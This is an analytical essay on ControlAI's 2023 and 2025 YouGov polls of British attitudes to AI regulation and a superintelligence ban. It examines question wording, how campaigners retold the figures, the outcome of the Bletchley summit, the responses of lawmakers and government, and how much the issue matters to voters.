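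Subtracting 10 points would leave support at 68% for a global watchdog and 69% for holding technology companies liable. Dupont and colleagues found almost the same support in 2024, 68% for their intergovernmental organisation and 70% for liability, with different wording and a different sponsor, so both majorities look solid. Support for preventing a rapid rise to superhuman AI would fall to 64% with 10 points subtracted and would remain a narrow majority with 20. But no British survey from the time tested that proposal in substantially different words, so the evidence for that majority is weaker.

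The majority for slowing AI down is the weakest. A 10-point reduction in support would eliminate it, and Public First's three-way question suggests that the share who actively want a slowdown is closer to a third.

Support for the treaty lies in between. A 10-point reduction would leave it at 50%, about the level AIPI found in the United States, and a question that mentioned the difficulty of enforcement might well have lowered it further. But lower support would not necessarily mean that a majority opposed the treaty. When Dupont and colleagues asked UK adults in 2024 whether trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, without proposing a ban or mentioning a treaty, only 21% said it was. ControlAI could fairly say that more people favoured such a treaty than opposed it, but whether a majority favoured it depends on how YouGov worded the question.

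## How the results were used and whether they held up

ControlAI's summary of the poll claimed a "mandate" for regulating AI at home and abroad, and assured both main parties that they could do so without alienating "a meaningful portion" of their voters. The results supported that assurance for a global watchdog, which only 8% opposed, but not for slowing AI down, which nearly a quarter opposed. ControlAI also directed readers to a report in the *i* newspaper. It is unclear how much attention the poll received elsewhere in the press or in Parliament.

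### How the figures changed in the retelling

Campaign for AI Safety left out the word "rapidly" when it repeated the 74% result. It also told its supporters that the poll showed "growing" support for strict regulation, although ControlAI was only weeks old and had no earlier poll to compare it with. A headline in the campaign's newsletter mentioned support for a "moratorium" on smarter-than-human AI, which would normally be temporary, but ControlAI had reported support for a ban.

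In their opening summary, Miotti and Wasil claimed strong British and American support for their proposals but mixed the two countries' results. Three of the five figures were American, including the 82% who wanted to slow AI down and the 82% who did not trust technology executives to regulate it. They described all five as "recent YouGov polling", which was literally true because YouGov ran both polls. But a British minister who read only the summary could easily have thought that 82% of British voters wanted a slowdown, rather than 57%.

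The paper's appendix separated the two countries but again left out the 57%. The paper also omitted the 60% who backed a treaty, which is odd because it asks governments to sign one. None of the figures it quoted was about a cap on computing power or a single international AGI project, so "these proposals" had less direct support than the summary implied.

### What happened at the summit

The Bletchley summit fell short of what Miotti and Wasil had defined in advance as an "adequate" result. That required all the attending governments to acknowledge that continued frontier development posed a risk of extinction, and to agree in principle to limit scaling and to require proof of safety before companies developed very advanced AI. An "excellent" result would have included concrete limits. In the Bletchley Declaration, the countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most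 capable models, but they accepted no limits on scaling. They also did not create the watchdog or the treaty that most of ControlAI's respondents supported.

ControlAI later claimed to have made AI a front-page topic, "reversed" an endorsement of scaling policies and kept them out of the summit's Declaration. The countries did leave scaling policies out, but ControlAI gives no evidence that its campaign was the reason, and other groups were campaigning at the same time. "Reversed" is also too strong, because the British government published its recommendations on responsible scaling two days after ControlAI published the poll. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks much like the policies ControlAI had opposed.

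ControlAI also lists a speech in which the prime minister recognised AI as a major extinction risk. Rishi Sunak did talk about extinction on 26 October, the day after the poll came out, but he told people not to lose sleep over it and said Britain would not rush to regulate. The front pages don't seem to have changed what the public associated with AI either. In the week of the summit, 18% of Britons thought first of the risk to humanity's survival, which YouGov described as essentially unchanged since it last asked.

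### The January 2025 poll

Fifteen months later, ControlAI commissioned another YouGov poll, which surveyed 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. ControlAI gave the results exclusively to TIME, where Perrigo (2025) reported in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* that 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI.

The 60% from 2025 matches the 2023 figure for an international treaty, but a treaty binds other countries too, while the law in the 2025 question might bind only Britain. The other 60% from 2023, for preventing superhuman AI outright, is a closer match. The table pairs the four closest results, using ControlAI's and Perrigo's paraphrases because ControlAI's summaries don't include the full questions.

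| October 2023 | | January 2025 | | Change | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities | 74% | Halt the quick development of superintelligence | 73% | −1 | ±2.6 |
| Outright prevent superhuman AI | 60% | Prohibit smarter-than-human AI | 60% | 0 | ±2.9 |
| Technology companies liable for harm | 79% | Companies legally accountable for harm from AI | 82% | +3 | ±2.3 |
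| Trust technology executives to decide about AI in the public interest | 12% | Trust them to act in the public interest on AI regulation | 9% | −3 | ±1.8 |

The last column allows for chance error in both samples. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the two sample sizes, 2,086 and 2,344, then

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂)

The first two results did not measurably change. The other two moved by slightly more than chance would usually explain, but ControlAI rounded its percentages, so a change of 3 points could be about 2. In that case, the rise in support for liability would be within the margin of error. The fall in trust would still be just outside it, though weighting widens the margin a little and the wording had changed. At most, the British public's trust in technology executives, already very low in 2023, had fallen slightly by 2025.

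The stability is evidence that the 2023 results were not caused by news coverage of AI in the weeks before the summit. It doesn't show that the original wording was neutral, because any bias in ControlAI's phrasing would have carried over to the second poll. ControlAI also describes a comparison between "the current unregulated approach" and a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". If YouGov's question was worded similarly, it made the framework sound much better.

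Some of the new questions were more informative. The largest majority, 87%, wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. This is close to the burden of proof that Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023, which the first poll did not test. At least 27% of the sample (87 minus 60) supported the proof requirement but not a ban on smarter-than-human AI. These people may have been willing to accept such AI if someone could show it was safe.

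Respondents were also more likely to support prohibiting AI that could escape from its environment (75%) than AI that could make itself smarter or more powerful (63%). This may be because escape is plainly a failure of control, while self-improvement could sound like progress.

### The lawmakers and the government

ControlAI released the poll with a statement signed by 16 British lawmakers from both major parties. The signatories asked for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and warned that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. They did not ask for a ban, which 60% of the public had apparently endorsed.

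ControlAI's list of supporting lawmakers grew quickly, passing 100 names by December 2025, as California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted 125 by 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster names were split almost evenly between the two houses, so roughly 46 of the 650 members of the House of Commons, about 7%, had signed. The supporters named in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI at the time of the Bletchley summit. ControlAI recruited its supporters almost entirely through cold outreach. The poll may have helped in those conversations, but there is no way to tell how many signatures it led to.

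The government moved much less. Labour had promised new AI rules before the 2024 election, but Perrigo reported that it had repeatedly delayed a bill while it tried to revive the economy. In January 2025, the month of the second poll, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, talked about "mainlining" AI into the nation's veins. The AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests companies' models, still could not force companies to change anything, although 74% of ControlAI's respondents wanted it to become a regulator.

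By 2026 ControlAI was openly calling for a ban, and some lawmakers joined it. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel had used a procedure that lets a backbencher propose a law in a short speech, and such bills rarely pass without government support.

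Burnham has since sounded closer to the campaigners. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control over AI systems, a much vaguer international commitment than a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described a government still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

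### Whether a British ban would be futile

When TIME published the 2025 results, a writer at BGR accepted the demand for proof of safety but called a ban "a futile endeavor". The writer asked why Britain should outlaw smarter-than-human AI if the rest of the world will develop it anyway. This objection is stronger against the 2025 question, which was about a law, than against the 2023 question about a treaty.

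Miotti's comments to TIME addressed the economic cost of a ban but didn't really address what it would achieve. He argued that Britain could pass "narrow, targeted, surgical" rules for the most powerful models without sacrificing growth, and that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems until they know how to prove them safe. He came closer to the second question in December 2025, when he told California Insider that "countries", in the plural, should prohibit superintelligence. The lawmakers' letter of September 2026 similarly asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency the next year to build a "coalition of the willing" for an international agreement.

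Miotti and Wasil had in effect conceded part of the objection in 2023, when they wrote that American leadership was particularly important because US companies were developing the most advanced systems. Their timetable started with one country and relied on pressure, such as restricting advanced chip exports to countries that stayed out, to bring in the others. A British ban would have some direct effect, since Google DeepMind is based in London, but the company could move the work abroad. The case for a national ban therefore depends mostly on whether other countries would follow, and neither poll's published results show whether people would still want the ban if other countries didn't.

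### Surveys by other organisations

ControlAI does not seem to have replaced its January 2025 British poll with a newer one. In 2026 the group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still linked to the TIME article. Other organisations have asked about AI since then, but mostly about general attitudes rather than a ban.

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) provides the best comparison with October 2023. The polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults in June 2026 and found that 52% thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023. The share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. The earlier figures probably come from Deltapoll's survey of 1,090 UK adults for GO-Science, conducted a week before ControlAI's poll. The four-point rise only just exceeds the margin of error, which is about 3.7 points for samples of these sizes, and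 it is small given how much AI changed over the period.

People's reasons for caution often had little to do with superintelligence. In the same survey, 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, most commonly because of concerns about the privacy and security of their data. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten expected it to destroy more jobs than it created. People with these worries might well support a ban on smarter-than-human AI, but the surveys don't show that they would.

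YouGov's own polling also suggests that Britons are concerned about AI. YouGov headlined a September 2026 article *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons had an unfavourable view of the big AI companies in October. *Thinking about the development of artificial intelligence (AI)* (YouGov, 2026) asked 4,668 adults in February which view came closest to their own, and the answers split 79%, 8% and 13%. Without the wording of those answers, it is unclear whether the result supports or contradicts ControlAI's.

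### How much the issue matters to people

A majority can favour a policy without caring much about it. ControlAI's polls provide little evidence of how important AI is to people, which survey researchers call the issue's salience. The 66% who agreed in 2023 that AI was an important issue did not have to rank it against other issues.

AI does not rank near the top when people can choose among many issues. In June 2026, the ONS (2026), the national statistics office, found that people most often considered the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%) important issues for the country. AI could still matter to voters through the economy, but as a threat to jobs.

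Polling on extinction shows how much answers depend on prompting. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without giving them a list. An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters. When YouGov asked directly about AI in December 2025, 75% were concerned that it could eventually threaten humanity, though only 29% were very concerned and 45% were somewhat concerned. The gap is large, but prompting isn't the only difference between the questions, since a person can be concerned about a threat without ranking it among the top three.

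Low salience helps explain why successive governments could leave these majorities unsatisfied. A voter who supports a ban in a poll but votes on hospitals and prices gives a minister little reason to take on the AI industry. Low salience also means opinion could change once politicians start arguing about a specific bill and people hear about its drawbacks.

### Smarter than which humans?

Far more people have now used AI themselves. About a third of UK adults had used ChatGPT by March 2023. In 2025/26, a survey by the government's science and technology department found that 56% used AI that produces human-like text or speech (DSIT, 2026). By October 2026, half of Britons were using AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

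This experience could change what people understand by "smarter-than-human". The phrase was already unclear in 2023, when Miotti and Wasil noted that GPT-4 had reached the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Someone who uses a much better model every week may feel that AI is already smarter than they are. They might then oppose a ban because they think it would take away a tool they rely on. Others may have learned how capable AI is and become more worried, or seen it make silly mistakes and concluded that smarter-than-human AI is still far off.

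ControlAI's two polls can't separate these effects. Both the 2023 and 2025 polls found 60% support, but what people thought they were banning may have changed. Citing the figure in support of Sobel's bill is a bigger problem, because the bill concerns superintelligence, which is usually a much higher bar. The 60% may include people who mainly wanted to stop existing chatbots, which the bill would not do. It could therefore be less popular than the polls' proposals, even though, taken literally, it would ban less and so ought to be at least as popular.
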